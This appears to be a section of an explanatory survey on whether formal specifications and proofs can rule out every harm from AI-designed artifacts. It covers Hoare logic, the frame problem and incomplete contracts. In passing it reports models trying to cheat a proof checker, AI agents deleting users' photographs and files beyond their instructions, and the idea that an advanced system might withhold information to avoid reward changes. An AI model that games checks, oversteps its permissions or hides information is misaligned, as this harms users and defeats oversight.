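# Can a specification list every harm an AI-designed artifact must not cause?

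## What a proof about a design guarantees and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical logic to prove that a program or another design has stated properties. Unlike a test, which tries a design on some inputs, a proof covers every input its assumptions allow. The method has stayed rare because the proofs take people a great deal of labour, but AI systems can now write many of them. This makes an old idea newly practical: someone who does not trust an AI system can ask it for a design and a proof that the design meets a written set of requirements, check the proof with a simple program, and use the design only if the check succeeds. The design, or artifact, may be a program, a plan, or a physical thing such as a molecule or a machine.

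A proof about a design shows that the design meets its written requirements. People mostly write down what they want an artifact to do, and an artifact that does it may also cause harm that the requirements leave out. An obvious fix is to list the forbidden harms too. Researchers disagree about whether anyone could finish such a list, and about what to do if nobody can.

### An untrusted designer and a trusted checker

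The arrangement is older than its use with AI. In the 1990s, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* described it for a computer that has to run a program from an unknown source. The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, a formal description of the conditions under which a foreign program may run. The supplier writes the program, proves that it obeys the policy, and sends both the program and the proof. The owner's machine checks the proof, which is quick, and then runs the program. In Necula's example, the program is a short piece of assembly code that adds up the integers in a list, and the proof shows that it reads only memory addresses the policy allows. If someone alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the program that runs still obeys the policy.

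The owner still has to trust the checking program and the policy. The checker can be very small. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system with fewer than 2,700 lines of trusted code, meaning code in which an error could let a false proof through. It is harder to be sure of the policy, because no proof checker can determine whether the policy forbids the right things.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, put a powerful AI in the supplier's place. They argue that no system, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood, so people can rely on a proof too complex for any human to have found. They divide the work into discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. People would still write the specification, with AI assistance to ensure that "all desirable properties are fully specified".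 Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can write a specification that complete.

AI systems can already write both the code and the proof for small programs. In *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues found that off-the-shelf language models solved 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a programming language with a largely automatic prover, and 27 percent in Lean, where less of the proving is automatic. Some models tried to cheat the checker, so the researchers had to screen answers for known tricks before counting them as successes.

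### What the certificate certifies

A specification states, in a formal language, the properties an artifact must have. A program's specification usually consists of a precondition, which describes the situations in which the program has to work, and a postcondition, which describes what must hold once it has finished. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced the notation P {Q} R for the claim that if P holds before program Q runs, then R holds when Q ends. A certificate is a proof of such a claim in a form that a simple program can check.

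One of Hoare's examples is a program that divides x by y through repeated subtraction and leaves a quotient q and a remainder r. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. He proved this in twelve lines, and described the property as a "necessary (but not sufficient)" condition for correctness. One reason it isn't sufficient is that the proof assumes the program finishes, which it never does when y is 0. Another is that the postcondition doesn't require x and y to keep their values. A program that just sets x, q and r to 0 and y to 1 satisfies it without doing any division, because 0 = 0 + 1 × 0 and 0 is smaller than 1.

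The proof guarantees only that if the program starts in any situation that satisfies P, and it ends, the final situation will satisfy R and everything R logically implies. Any aspect of the result that R does not determine may be nothing like what the user had in mind.

### The disk-cleaning program

Suppose a computer's disk is nearly full, and its owner asks an AI for a program to clean it. The postcondition is "at least 20 GB is free and the system starts". The precondition is that the system starts now and that the folders it does not need for starting take up at least 20 GB. The AI returns a program that deletes those folders, largest first, until 20 GB is free. The largest holds the owner's photographs, so the program would delete them first.

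The accompanying proof is correct. At every round, the system still starts, because the program has touched nothing that start-up needs. The free space and the space occupied by the remaining unneeded folders also total at least 20 GB, because they did at the start and deleting a folder only turns its space into free space. Each round removes a folder, so the program must eventually stop. It stops either because 20 GB is free or because no unneeded folders remain, in which case the free space alone must be at least 20 GB. The postcondition therefore holds and the checker accepts the proof, even though the program has deleted the photographs.

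Real AI agents have also destroyed people's files, but for a different reason. According to The Indian Express' *‘I nearly had a heart attack’*, the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's agent Claude Cowork to organise his wife's desktop and gave it permission to delete temporary Office files; by his own account, it deleted a folder with fifteen years of family photographs. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* describes a test of a clean-up script in which the last step of the test erased the developer's home directory because the code reused a variable name. Both losses came from errors of execution, and neither case involved a specification or proof. A certificate would have helped in both cases if the specification had limited deletions to temporary files. The imagined program, by contrast, executes its task correctly and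 causes the loss because its specification is missing a clause.

Whether a missing clause is dangerous depends on the task, the environment and the available actions, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. If the operating system let the cleaning program write only to a folder of temporary files, the photographs would survive even with the same incomplete postcondition.

### Outputs and outcomes

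*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes specifications that relate inputs to outputs from those that relate inputs to outcomes. The claim that a sorting program returns its list in ascending order concerns only its output, so the program's text is enough to settle it. Proving a claim about outcomes, such as that nobody loses anything they value, also requires a mathematical description of the surrounding world. The proposed scheme therefore includes a world model alongside the specification and the verifier.

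The disk example is an intermediate case. The claim "the system starts" already depends on a description of how the machine starts, and Hoare pointed out that a proof about a program applies to a running computer only if the compiler and the hardware behave as the axioms assume. The gap between what is proved and what happens is wider for physical artifacts. A proof may establish many things about the structure of a molecule that an AI outputs, but whether the molecule poisons people depends on facts about human cells that, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, nobody can deduce from physics alone.

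### Three faults behind a valid certificate

An artifact with a valid certificate may still do harm simply because its specification misstates a requirement. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, describe a program that must report whether a list is a sorted list rotated by some number of places. A draft postcondition required only that the list have that form if the program answers true, so a program that always answers false satisfies it. The team found defects in roughly 10 percent of the reference specifications in two published benchmarks. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, reports the same mistake in a specification for finding the elements that two lists share. Returning an empty list satisfies it, although expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

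Misstatements like these are common, but they can be caught in practice because somebody knows the right answer for a concrete input. Both works describe the same kind of test, which replaces a correct answer with a wrong one and checks whether the specification still accepts it.

The photographs are a case of omission, where people know of a harm but the specification has no clause against it. The author may forget the clause or have no way to write it. For example, a ban on deleting "anything the owner would miss" needs a formal account of what people miss. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) lists content recommendation, email drafting and translation as extremely hard to specify, and reports a conjecture that many tasks have no formal description shorter than a million lines of code.

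Then there are harms that nobody had thought of, and these are the centre of the whole subject. They are awkward to illustrate, since any harm that appears in an example has by then occurred to someone. But suppose a corrected cleaning program spares all personal files and deletes only stored copies of updates and web pages. Millions of people install it. Their computers all run it at the same hour of the night and fetch the deleted copies again in the morning, and the surge overloads a network that hospitals use. Every copy of the program meets its specification. The author never pictured more than one machine, and neither did the reviewers. (A network engineer might protest that she would have seen it coming, and how often such protests are right is itself in dispute.)

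Forgetting to list a harm is different from this last fault, which is failing to conceive of the harm at all. The lost photographs are evidence that authors forget clauses, but not that an author would have failed to think of photographs if someone had asked. Asking can also bring to light harms that nobody had foreseen. *Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, describes asking a client whether the specification should allow some behaviour and hearing that the client had never thought about that situation. After that question, a specification can address a harm in that situation, so more questions leave fewer unforeseen harms. It is less clear how far this goes. For Lahiri, the user is the only judge of whether a specification is correct, and a user who sees a wrong answer can usually recognise it. But users cannot reject a specification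 for leaving out a harm they have never conceived of.

### Two senses of "safety"

This gap is easy to overlook because "safety" means something different in formal methods than in everyday speech. In formal methods, a safety property is a claim that some defined bad thing never happens, so any violation occurs at a definite moment in a run of the program. "The program never writes outside the temporary folder" is a safety property, but "the program eventually finishes" is not, because a program that is still running might finish later. In everyday speech, a thing is safe if it does no harm, whether or not anyone has described the harm in advance.

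In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues say they use "safety" to mean the most important specifications of correct behaviour, rather than in the strict sense, for which they cite a 1987 paper by Alpern and Schneider. Other writers switch between the two senses within a sentence. Appel and Felty, working on proof-carrying code at Bell Laboratories, wrote that a host may want assurance that a foreign program "does no harm", then immediately spelled this out as a list of forbidden acts, starting with access to unauthorized resources. A proof can show that a program never performs the listed acts, but whether the program is safe in the everyday sense depends on what the list leaves out.

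### Closed and open worlds

For the disk, one clause is enough to repair the specification, the requirement that nothing changes except the contents of the temporary folder. This protects the photographs, the tax records and the files the owner has forgotten, even if the clause's author never thought of them. Logicians call this a frame condition. It works because a file system is a closed world, meaning that there is a complete list of everything that can change, so anything not listed as changing can be assumed to stay the same.

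Even in a closed world, a proof depends on a correct description of that world. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, relays a Reddit user's story of a coding agent that was told to leave the original files alone but reached them through folder links and deleted about 48,000 of them in less than two minutes.

In an open world, effects can involve things that the specification has no terms for. *On Specifying for Trustworthiness* (2022) gives a modest example of an unstated assumption: an automated synthesis produced a different result once the specification said that walls cannot move. People following instructions supply such assumptions from common sense. The frame condition doesn't help with a new drug. "Nothing changes except the patient's blood pressure" would rule out every drug, and nobody has a complete list of the things in a body, or in the river downstream of a factory,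 that "nothing" would have to cover. The corrected cleaning program can have the same problem. It may leave every protected file unchanged and still bring down the hospital's network, which is not part of the file system.

Some argue that no list of forbidden effects can be complete in an open world. Safety engineers respond with hazard analysis, a structured search for the ways a system could cause loss, done before the system is used. Others would replace the list with a general definition of harm, compute bounds on an artifact's effects in a world model, or limit how much change of any kind a design may cause. These groups disagree about whether people could have foreseen the harms of past technologies, whether optimization makes the harms that a specification omits more likely, and whether anyone can judge harm from a design before it is used.

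## The frame, ramification and qualification problems

The clause that protected the photographs, that nothing changes except the contents of the temporary folder, is easy to state in English, but researchers in artificial intelligence took about two decades to state it in logic. They wanted programs that could reason about the effects of actions, and they ran into three connected problems. The frame problem is how to state what an action leaves unchanged. The ramification problem is how to account for an action's indirect effects. The qualification problem is how to state the conditions under which an action works, when nobody can list them all. Anyone who writes a specification for an AI-designed artifact faces the same problems, and the solutions show how far one clause can protect things its author never thought of.

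### Writing down what stays the same

McCarthy and Hayes named the frame problem in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (1969), which also set out the situation calculus, a way of describing a changing world in formal logic. Certain facts hold in each situation, and an action leads from one situation to the next. An effect axiom states what an action brings about.

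The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two effect axioms, one for painting an object and one for moving it. Suppose someone paints a red block blue and then moves it from a table to a shelf. Anyone would conclude that the block on the shelf is blue. The two axioms imply only that the block is on the shelf and has some colour, because neither rules out that the move changed its colour. Proving that the block is still blue requires a frame axiom, which states that moving an object leaves its colour unchanged. Painting also requires a frame axiom, which states that painting an object leaves its position unchanged.

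Two actions and two properties make four pairs, and two of them need frame axioms. Ten actions and twenty properties make 200 pairs. If each action changes one property, ten of those pairs need effect axioms and the other 190 need frame axioms. One axiom can cover every block, so adding blocks requires no new axioms, but each new property needs a frame axiom for nearly every action.

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give an everyday example. John wakes up and then eats breakfast. Without a further axiom, nobody can prove that he is still awake. In a purely deductive system, any event might change any fact unless an axiom rules it out, whereas people assume that most events leave most facts unchanged. An axiom that facts never change would not help, because John eventually goes back to bed.

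### Indirect effects and missing conditions

Frame axioms are also easy to get wrong. "Moving an object leaves every other object where it was" is false for a tray with a cup on it. The cup's new position is a ramification of moving the tray. The effect axiom for moving covers only the object moved, but the cup's position also changes because the cup is on the tray and the tray is now elsewhere. Deleting a file has ramifications too. It increases the free space, breaks any shortcut that points to the file, and may stop another program that reads it.

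The qualification problem concerns what must be true before the action. In *Circumscription* (1980), McCarthy considers the rule that people can cross a river in a rowboat. For the rule to hold, the oars and rowlocks must be present and unbroken, and they must fit each other. An author can add conditions until the rule is almost impossible to apply, and readers will still think of new ones.

McCarthy develops the point with a well-known puzzle. Three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a two-seat boat, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. McCarthy imagines a solver who suggests walking half a mile upstream and using a bridge. The puzzle doesn't mention a bridge, but it doesn't exclude one either. If the questioner excludes bridges, the solver proposes a helicopter, and then a winged horse. When shown the intended solution, the solver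 objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it.

The solver finds both means and obstacles that the puzzle doesn't mention. The disk-cleaning program that deletes photographs is like the solver who uses the bridge, because it meets its postcondition by a means the specification didn't rule out. The leaking boat is an obstacle, and it corresponds to a gap in the precondition. For example, if the disk's hardware is failing, the proof about the cleaning program is still valid, but it applies only to a working machine.

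### Circumscription

McCarthy's answer was circumscription, a rule for jumping to the conclusion that the things known to have some property are the only things that have it. Let A be a statement of what someone knows about a property P. The circumscription of P in A is the formula

A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

where Φ may be any property the reasoner chooses to substitute. In words: if Φ meets every condition that A places on P, and everything with Φ also has P, then nothing else has P. The effect is that P applies to as few things as the known facts allow.

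Suppose someone knows only that a, b and c are blocks. Substituting "is a, b or c" for Φ makes both conditions true, and it follows that there are no other blocks. If the person then learns that d is also a block, they must withdraw that conclusion. Reasoning is called non-monotonic when a new premise can remove an old conclusion, which never happens in ordinary logic.

For the rowboat, the rule becomes that a boat can cross the river unless something prevents it, and the reasoner circumscribes "prevents". If the known facts do not imply a leak or a monster, the reasoner concludes that the boat works. The language must then include a vague category of "somethings" that may prevent a crossing, but McCarthy thought the approach was worth this drawback.

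McCarthy acknowledged that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all the relevant facts into account. A puzzle comes with a convention that nothing exists beyond what its text and common sense imply, so circumscription can work there as a rule of inference. For a real river crossing, he called it "a rule of conjecture". He didn't think probabilities would help, because people settle on the normal reading before they think of the sea monster, and nobody assigns a probability to a possibility they haven't considered. For the same reason, a risk estimate leaves out unforeseen harms.

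### The Yale shooting problem

McCarthy (1984), in *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge*, applied the method to the frame problem. A single axiom would replace the 190: a fact that holds before an event still holds afterwards, unless the fact is abnormal with respect to that event. The reasoner then circumscribes "abnormal", assuming as few exceptions as possible. In later comments, McCarthy (1985) agreed with Drew McDermott that formal non-monotonic reasoning had essentially solved the frame problem in its narrow sense.

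Within a year McDermott and his Yale colleague Steve Hanks had a counterexample. Someone loads a gun, waits, and shoots a person who is alive at the start. Under the axioms, loading makes the gun loaded, shooting a loaded gun kills the person, and facts normally persist, so the person should die.

On the intended reading, the gun stays loaded during the wait and the person dies from the shot. The one abnormality is that being alive fails to persist through the shooting. On another reading, the gun mysteriously becomes unloaded during the wait, so the shot does nothing and the person lives. Here the one abnormality is that being loaded fails to persist through the waiting. Neither set of abnormalities contains the other, so both count as minimal. Circumscription supports only what is true on both readings, so it does not support the conclusion that the person dies. Hanks and McDermott found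 the same failure in two rival logics, Raymond Reiter's default logic and McDermott's own.

Making change as rare as possible is different from allowing only changes that have a cause. In a January 1986 reply, McCarthy (1986) conceded that his current method did not do what he wanted in some cases. He wasn't yet sure whether to change circumscription, the axioms about abnormality, or both.

### Successor state axioms

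Reiter (1991), in *The frame problem in the situation calculus*, took another route. For each fact that can change, the author lists every action that makes it true and every action that makes it false, and then asserts that the lists are complete. The result is a successor state axiom. For the gun it could be

Loaded(do(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

where do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. In words: the gun is loaded after an action if and only if the action was loading it, or it was loaded already and the action was not unloading it. (This gun never runs out of bullets.) Waiting is neither loading nor unloading, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills.

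With ten actions and twenty properties, the author now writes twenty of these axioms instead of ten effect axioms and 190 frame axioms. Fewer are needed because the words "only if" turn a list of known causes into a claim that there are no others. If damp can ruin the cartridges but the author forgot about it, the axiom still implies that the gun will fire.

Reiter calls this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his subtitle, and it is simple only when there are no ramifications. Somebody has to realise that the axiom for the cup's position must mention moving the tray, and write that in. Later researchers found ways to derive such entries automatically from general laws, such as "whatever stands on a thing moves with it", but somebody still has to supply the laws.

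Thielscher (1999) points out in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* that the axioms also leave a computational problem. They settle how to represent what stays the same, but not how to infer it efficiently. To determine whether a file survives a thousand actions, a reasoner may have to carry that fact through every step. Thielscher's fluent calculus represents the whole state as one term, and an action changes only the parts of the term that it affects.

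Reiter had also proposed a frame default, which assumes that a fact true before an action will still be true afterward unless something known contradicts this. His *On Reasoning by Default* listed it next to the closed-world assumption, which treats anything not known to be true as false. According to Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, the frame default remained untested and suspect for years, until work on logic programming and on fast solvers for logical formulas vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications.

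### Dennett's robots

Philosophers took up the frame problem in a wider sense. In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett describes a robot, R1, whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. R1 works out that pulling the wagon out of the room will bring the battery out, and does so. R1 knows that the bomb is on the wagon too, but does not infer that the bomb will also come out.

Its designers build a second robot, R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before acting. The bomb explodes just after R1D1 has proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The designers then teach the next model, R2D1, to ignore irrelevant consequences. It sits outside the room, adding thousands of them to a list of things to ignore, until its bomb goes off as well.

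R1 overlooked a ramification, which a successor state axiom for the bomb's position would have corrected. The other two robots failed at a wider problem that Dennett, borrowing a phrase from Hayes, calls "the whole pudding": how anyone picks out the few consequences that matter from everything they know, quickly enough to act. Dennett suspected that solutions to the narrow problem might just move the difficulty elsewhere. McCarthy wanted to keep the name "frame problem" for the narrow one, so a writer who calls it solved and another who calls it open may mean different problems.

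The narrow frame problem counts as solved. Given a fixed list of changeable facts and a fixed list of actions with known effects, an author can write a short description that implies which facts each action leaves unchanged, and programs can compute with it. The ramification problem counts as solved where someone has written down the links between facts. The qualification problem has an answer that is good enough for planning, since a traveller can assume the boat is sound and think again if it leaks, but no answer guarantees that the assumption is true. Dennett's wider problem looks less hopeless in practice than it did to him, because present-day language models plan everyday errands without any frame axioms, although the plausibility of a plan doesn't prove that it is correct.

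A certificate avoids the time pressure in Dennett's problem. Nobody has to prove a design safe by a deadline, and R1D1 might have reached the conclusion about the bomb if it had had enough time. But someone must still judge which consequences are harms. The robots' task in the parable is also easier in one respect, because R1 has a term for bombs and knows where this one is. A robot without that term could deduce consequences forever and never reach the one that matters.

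### "And nothing else" in program specifications

Program specifications have their own frame problem. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter give examples in which specifications with preconditions and postconditions become long and hard to change. They attribute this to the lack of any way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else", and relate it to the frame problem in AI.

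Hoare's division program, from the previous section, is a small example. Its postcondition did not require x and y to keep their values, so a program could satisfy it by overwriting both. Adding the clause "modifies only q and r" excludes that program. Many specification languages now provide such a clause, under a keyword like "modifies", "assignable" or "assigns". A frame axiom is an assumption about how the world behaves, whereas a "modifies" clause is a requirement on the program that the verifier checks against the code.

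AI systems can write these clauses too. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language to Verified C*, had a language model produce C programs and contracts that may contain frame conditions. On three benchmarks, their method raised the share of programs that passed verification and matched the stated requirement from 5.5 to 44.5 percent, from 44.3 to 80.0 percent, and from 6.5 to 58.7 percent. They added the check against the requirement because a proof may show only that a program satisfies a weak contract. But that check compares the contract with the user's request, so it can't detect a harm that is missing from both.

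Separation logic, an extension of Hoare's logic for programs that alter memory, builds the idea into the rules of proof. Its frame rule is

from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

Here {P} C {Q} is a newer notation for Hoare's claim about a program C, its precondition P and its postcondition Q, with the added requirement that C runs without error. The formula P ∗ R means that memory divides into two parts that do not overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. The rule is valid because a proof of {P} C {Q} in this logic also shows that C uses only the memory described by P, plus any new memory it obtains while running. Whatever was true of the rest therefore stays true. (A side condition stops C from assigning to variables that R mentions.)

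The frame rule of separation logic lets someone who has proved that a program sorts the list x conclude that it leaves a separate list y unchanged, although the proof never mentions y. Any statement about the rest of memory that was true before the program ran is still true afterwards, including one that nobody had formulated when the proof was written. Because each piece of code needs a proof only about the memory it uses, the rule has made automatic analysis practical for codebases with tens of millions of lines.

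### The disk cleaner with a frame condition

The same idea repairs the disk-cleaning specification. Suppose the system keeps its temporary copies in a cache folder, and the owner adds a clause to the postcondition: "every file that was outside the cache folder is still there, with the same contents". The original program deletes the folder with the photographs, which makes the new clause false, so no valid proof exists and the checker rejects the program.

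If the disk is full and the cache holds only 5 GB, no program can free 20 GB without violating the clause, so the owner gets no program. The precondition must also require that the cache holds enough.

A frame condition such as "Nothing changes outside the cache folder" is too strong if taken literally, because the program is supposed to change the amount of free space, which is not in the folder. Many systems also update a log or a search index whenever a file is deleted. The specification's author has to allow these ramifications, and must decide for each one that this kind of change is harmless. An impact measure is similar to a frame condition, but it scores the amount of change instead of forbidding it.

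The clause is also weaker than it looks, because it compares only the beginning with the end. A program could satisfy it while moving the photographs into temporary memory and putting them back before finishing, but a power cut halfway through would destroy them. Separation logic is stricter, because a proved program cannot touch existing data, even briefly, unless the precondition covers the memory that holds it.

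### Kinds of things the specification has no words for

The clause protects the photographs because they are files, and "file" is a word in the specification. It covers every file, including those nobody remembers, but nothing else. To protect the hospitals' network, the author would need terms for networks and their load, and people add such terms when they have already thought that a network might be harmed. The same limit applies to the frame rule, where R can be any statement about memory but not about anything else, and to successor state axioms, which exist only for facts that someone has named.

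A program can also harm something the specification names through a channel the specification leaves out. A cleaning program that sends the owner's tax records to a stranger satisfies the clause because it only reads the files, and the specification has no terms for who knows what. Timing is another channel. Suppose a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake. It modifies nothing and always gives the right answer, but it takes slightly longer when more of the opening letters are correct, so an attacker who measures the delay can work out the password letter by letter. Heat can also do damage. A program that changes only permitted files may still overheat a laptop left on a bed by running the processor at full power for hours.

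Brachman and Levesque (2005) list what a basic version of the situation calculus leaves out. It cannot express how long actions take or when they happen, describe two actions at once, or represent hidden outside actions or unnamed events. The overloaded network involves nearly all of these omissions, since it requires millions of programs acting at the same hour and hospital traffic that none of their specifications mention. Logicians have built versions with time and simultaneous actions, and verifiers can check limits on a program's running time, but somebody has to recognise a channel before an extension can deal with it.

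McCarthy (1987) was dissatisfied with fixed lists even for common-sense reasoning. He noted that using frames reduces the number of axioms to the number of actions, but he thought the notation was probably too rigid for a growing store of common-sense knowledge. To handle an open world, he used a vague category, "something wrong with the boat", which lets a reasoner refer to problems nobody has named. A specification could include a similar term, "something harmed", and require that nothing fall under it.

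To prove that requirement, the verifier would need to know what counts as harm. Circumscription would answer this by assuming that the only harms are those that follow from the facts at hand. This is a reasonable way for a traveller to decide to get into the boat. It would be a mistake in a safety certificate, because the fewer harms the author knew about, the easier the proof would be.

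## The case that no list of harms can be complete

A requirement that an artifact cause no harm is only as good as its account of harm. A complete account would let a checker reject every harmful design and accept every harmless one. People who doubt that anyone could write one give three reasons. The specification's language may have no word for what is harmed, there may be too many circumstances to list, and people disagree about what harm is. Writers often treat these as one argument, but a reply to one may not answer the others.

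### Harms the language has no word for

The vocabulary argument can be made precise. Suppose two situations are identical in everything the specification can describe, but someone is harmed in only one of them. Every statement in the specification's language is then true in both or false in both, so no clause can permit the harmless situation and forbid the harmful one. For example, if the files are identical on two mornings but the hospitals' network is overloaded on only one, no clause about files can distinguish between the two mornings.

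Smith (1985) gave an early version of this argument in *The Limits of Correctness*, using a real false alarm as the example. On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely, partly because Khrushchev was in New York, and the United States did not retaliate. Smith saw no reason to think that proving the system correct would have revealed the problem. The specification would have relied on the same model of the sky as the program, and that model left out the moon's reflection.

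According to Smith, a model stands between a program and the world. A proof shows that the program and the specification agree, given the model, but not that the model fits the world. He wanted computer scientists to call this "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He also thought the gap between model and world was permanent, because a model is useful only if it leaves things out, and a machine acts in the whole world, including the parts its model omits. For example, some traffic lights detect cars by their metal, and a bicycle has too little metal to trigger them.

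Smith asks the reader to write a contract for a refrigerator that stays between 3 and 6 degrees, uses at most 200 watts, costs less than $100 to make and holds half a cubic metre. The buyer also relies on hundreds of properties that the contract omits. For example, the refrigerator must not be a cold plastic bag or fire projectiles when the door opens. Whether it meets the temperature requirement also depends on how people use it, since a customer could put a running toaster inside.

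These examples are weaker than the argument they illustrate, because both show people leaving out something they could have named. The designers at Thule had a word for the moon, and anyone can write "no projectiles" once they think of it. The vocabulary argument applies only to a fixed language, and people can add terms. The conclusion that no list will ever be complete requires a stronger claim, that some harm always remains unlisted whatever terms people add. Smith's point that all models are partial doesn't establish this, because much of what a model leaves out is harmless. He notes that models of traffic ignore the temperaments of taxi drivers.

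Smith accepted that the task is easier in areas where people have clearly defined the relevant objects and properties in advance, such as warehouse inventories. The Galois essay lists similar areas from practice: compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small cores of some operating systems). Outside such areas, even the wanted behaviour can be hard to describe. Galois spent several years on a formal specification of the PDF document format. Many real PDF files break the published standard, and each reader program repairs them in its own way, so the finished specification did not match existing readers or settle how readers should behave.

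### Whether anyone can verify a running program

A related objection would apply even to a complete list. Fetzer (1988) argued in *Program verification* that people can prove things about algorithms, which are logical structures, but not about programs, which cause events in physical machines. He concluded that no one could completely guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

Many computer scientists were furious. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal that had published Fetzer, protested that verification had never aimed at an absolute guarantee. But Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, quotes Hoare's claim that pure deduction from a program's text can, in principle, reveal all the consequences of running it. Barwise thought both sides were arguing about the gap between a mathematical model and the thing it models, a gap that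 exists wherever people apply mathematics. He considered the gap unusually small for computers, because people understand how computers work and can model them faithfully.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, gives a shorter refutation of the claim that verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, a one-step proof shows that the program satisfies it. Every harmful program also satisfies that specification, which illustrates the problem with leaving harms out of a specification.

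Barwise's defence works for computers because engineers make a logic gate to behave like its mathematical counterpart and can test whether it does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an artifact's surroundings, such as a river or a human body, because nobody made them to fit a model.

### Too many circumstances to list

Economists and lawyers had studied a similar problem for decades before *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applied their work to AI. A complete contingent contract would state what an agent receives for every action in every possible state of the world. Real contracts fall far short of this. "Deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" states no exceptions, but neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas.

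Contracts have gaps partly because the parties can't think of everything, and thinking of more takes time and money. The parties may also leave out a term because it depends on a fact that they both know but a court couldn't verify. Some gaps are deliberate, because the parties expect to know more later or to have a court settle the matter. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find counterparts to most of these causes in the reward functions used to train AI systems, and conclude that errors in reward functions are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models, which have too many possible outputs for anyone to state the right response to each.

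However, the number of possible situations does little by itself to prove that a list must be incomplete. A situation with forty yes-or-no features has about a trillion variants, but the two-word rule "no lead" covers them all. Hoare's short proof about division likewise covered infinitely many pairs of numbers. The enumeration argument therefore needs the further premise that harmful circumstances have too little in common for any manageable set of rules to cover them.

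The example of the peas suggests how that premise might be true. A lawyer would cover hurricanes, floods and wars with a phrase like "events beyond the seller's control". The phrase is short and fairly complete, but somebody has to judge which events it covers. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts work because law and custom supply the missing terms, and they want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps in the same way. Smith made the same observation about soldiers, whose orders are always incomplete and who are expected to use judgement. A simple proof checker has no judgement, so a person must either apply a vague rule or first make it exact, and the exact version may leave out cases that the vague one covered.

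A contract may also have a gap because one party knows about a circumstance and gains by keeping quiet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that this carries over directly to machines, which don't bargain over their rewards, but they suggest that an advanced system might withhold information if it expected people to rewrite its reward function. An untrusted designer is in a similar position when it knows of a harm the specification omits, because it only has to give the checker a proof.

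### Writing rules about losses instead of causes

A well-known reply from economics is that circumstances nobody can describe may not matter. People care about circumstances for what they gain or lose by them, so *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) argues that they can make contracts about the gains and losses. For example, a buyer and a seller may be unable to describe the good they will trade next year, but able to put probabilities on what it will be worth to the buyer and cost the seller. They can sign a contract about these amounts and fill in the physical details later. Maskin and Tirole proved that, under certain conditions, both do as well as if they had been able to describe everything at the start.

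Either party might lie about the amounts, but *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) shows how fines can prevent this. Suppose the good turns out to be worth 100 to the buyer, who claims 60 in order to pay less. If the seller challenges the claim, the buyer pays a fine and must choose between buying the good for 80 and not trading at all. Someone who valued it at 60 would refuse, but this buyer accepts and so reveals the lie. If the buyer had told the truth, the challenge would have failed and the seller would have paid a fine twice as large as the one received from the buyer. Neither party therefore gains by lying or by making a false challenge.

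For artifacts, this idea would mean replacing the list of harms with a limit on losses, whatever their cause. That would avoid both the vocabulary argument and the enumeration argument. The proposals for a general definition of harm have a similar aim. But the theorem depends on conditions that an AI-designed artifact may not meet.

One assumption is that the parties can forecast their possible gains and losses. Maskin concedes that this "may well be too much to expect". It is a lot to expect of people who don't foresee the overloaded network. Tirole (1999), in *Incomplete Contracts*, discusses the tension in assuming that people are rational enough to make such forecasts but unable to describe what will happen. The combination is at least possible, since *Unforeseen Contingencies* describes an environment so complex that people can compute their expected payoffs but can't describe the relevant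 events even approximately.

Timing is a bigger obstacle. Maskin's buyer and seller fill in the details after both have learned what happened, and fines deter them from lying. That might work for compensating someone who has lost photographs, but a certificate must exist before anyone uses the artifact, when the parties have no outcome to report. The theorem also covers only the people who sign the contract, which excludes the hospitals' patients.

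The proof also depends on a technical assumption that the best contract leaves each party equally well off in any two states that differ only in ways that don't affect their preferences. Maskin and Tirole note that this assumption fails in the standard model of an employer who can't observe a worker's effort. The best contract there pays the worker more when profits are high, because high profits are evidence of effort, even if the level of profit doesn't change how anyone values money. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare AI alignment to the principal-agent relationship that this model describes.

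### Disagreement about what harm is

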